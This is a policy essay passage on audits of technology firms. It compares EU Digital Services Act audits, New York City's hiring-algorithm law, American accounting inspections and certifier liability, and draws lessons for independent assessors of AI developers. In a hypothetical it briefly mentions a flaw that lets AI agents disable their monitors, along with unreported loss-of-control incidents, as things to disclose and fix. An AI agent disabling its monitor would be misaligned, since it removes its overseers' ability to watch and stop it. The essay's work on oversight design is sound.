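The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies to respond to audit findings. Since 2023, the largest online platforms and search engines have had to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. The auditor's overall opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single failed obligation makes it negative. The auditor must recommend changes unless the opinion is positive without comments. The company then has a month to write a response that either adopts each recommendation or explains why not. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit. It may redact some confidential or dangerous details, but it must give regulators the complete versions and its reasons for each cut.

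Several large platforms received negative overall opinions in the first round, published in late 2024, so these auditors were evidently willing to criticize the companies that paid them. But the opinions were hard to compare, because many of the Act's duties are vague and auditors often relied on benchmarks that the platforms supplied. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones readers most wanted to know about.

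The audits also did not lead quickly to penalties. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before any audit existed. Published audits may still have pushed platforms to make smaller fixes, since each platform had to respond publicly to the recommendations. An AI developer could adopt this practice now by promising to publish a reply to every recommendation within a month.

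New York City's law on hiring algorithms shows that violations can be hard to identify when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to get a yearly independent audit for bias and post a summary online. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. They couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law, because an employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its managers exercised enough judgement for the law not to apply.

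Enforcement relied largely on complaints, and rejected candidates rarely know what software screened them. When the city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies, it found one apparent violation. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and reported at least 17 possible violations in December 2025.

SB 53 has some of the same weakness, because the developer is the first to judge whether an incident is "critical". A better rule would require the developer to record every loss of control and every decision not to report one. An official could then check a random sample of those decisions. If the developer had misclassified ten of 80 incidents, a sample of twelve would have about an 82% chance of including at least one of the ten.

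American audit inspectors reward audit firms for fixing problems by keeping some criticisms private. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that oversees American auditors, publishes the faults it finds in particular audits without naming the companies audited. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control system private unless the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

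This gives firms a strong reason to repair their systems, and an outside body decides whether they have. It also means investors can rely for a year or more on a firm whose quality controls the inspectors consider defective. Deloitte was the first of the four largest firms publicly shown to have missed the deadline, when the board published its criticisms of the firm in October 2011, from an inspection in 2007.

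### Urgent and dangerous findings

For most findings about AI, the European arrangement is the best of the three. Readers see both the criticism and the developer's response, and can ask the next year whether the developer did what it promised. But the arrangement is too slow for an emergency. The first European audits covered periods that began in August 2023, so the public might not have learned until November 2024 about a failure in September 2023.

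The accountants' rule is better for a finding that would help an attacker, such as a command that lets any agent disable its monitor. The developer gets time to fix the flaw before anyone describes it publicly, and loses that protection if it does nothing. But the 12 months the rule allows is far too long in an industry where Google released four frontier models in one autumn. People at risk also need to know that a problem exists, and under the rule they are not told.

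A combination would probably work best. Suppose the assessor discovers the command on 1 March. It tells the developer, the board committee and a public authority within 24 hours. The developer stops the affected agents, or gives the authority a written reason for continuing. By 31 March, the assessor announces that it has found a serious flaw in the monitoring and says whether the developer has stopped the agents, but doesn't describe the command. By 30 May, it publishes the details if an outsider has confirmed the fix. If no outsider has confirmed it by then, the authority decides which details are safe to release, and the assessor announces that the developer missed the deadline.

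The early notice carries some risk because an attacker who knows a flaw exists may look harder for it. If even that notice would be dangerous, the authority could postpone it for a fixed period, but the developer shouldn't be able to. Without a law, an AI security institute could act as the authority by agreement, but it couldn't force anyone to stop an agent, so a developer could still ignore the finding.

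### When the assessor is wrong

An assessor may wrongly report that monitoring covers every agent, and someone may be harmed as a result. Whether the assessor should pay damages is an old question in other fields.

American and British courts have mostly protected auditors from negligence claims by strangers who relied on their reports. In 1931, New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue accountants for mere negligence when it was not their client, fearing claims of unlimited size from an unlimited number of people. Britain's highest court ruled similarly on claims by investors in 1990. Auditors can still be liable to strangers for fraud. Anyone can read an AI assessor's public findings, so ordinary negligence claims by the public would probably face the same obstacle, particularly for financial loss.

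The case of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, is a closer comparison because the harm was physical. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved PIP's quality system for years while PIP secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV announced its inspections in advance, and PIP hid the evidence before they began. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that such a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the products, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. European rules now require surprise inspections of medical device makers at least once every five years.

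Liability would give an assessor a reason to be thorough. In the earlier example, the thorough assessor issued 74 clean reports, 2 of them wrong, and the weak one issued 94, 14 of them wrong. If each wrong report cost its assessor $100 million, insurance would have to cover an average of $2.7 million per clean report for the thorough assessor and $14.9 million for the weak one. Insurers would want to know each assessor's miss rate, which readers can't find out for themselves.

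But $2.7 million per report would be a heavy burden on a nonprofit such as METR. Large commercial firms could afford it more easily, but they are also the most likely to have other business with developers. No insurer could cover the worst harms people fear from AI. Assessors might also respond by printing a notice that nobody should rely on the report, which would defeat the purpose of publishing it.

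One-sided liability would also distort findings. If a developer can sue over a false accusation but the public can't sue over a false reassurance, the assessor has a legal reason to hold back criticism. Developers should therefore agree not to sue over honest mistakes. The open letter of September 2026 made a similar request, asking them not to retaliate for unflattering findings.

A reasonable rule would make assessors liable for lying, claiming to have done work they skipped, or ignoring an obvious warning, but not for missing something despite a careful examination. If the developer deceived the assessor, the developer should be liable. An assessor that published its methods and limits could more easily show that it had been careful. California has taken a small step in this direction. A registered auditor that breaks AB 1405's rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney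 general, and the state must consider material misrepresentations in audit reports when it decides whether to suspend a verification organization.

The assessor's report also shouldn't excuse the developer. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil claims if a private body had certified their model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A careless certification could have left injured people with nobody to sue. Under the final law, an audit done to the state's standards is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide it. A developer gets some credit for inviting a serious examination, but a court can still ask what the assessor saw and what the developer did about it.
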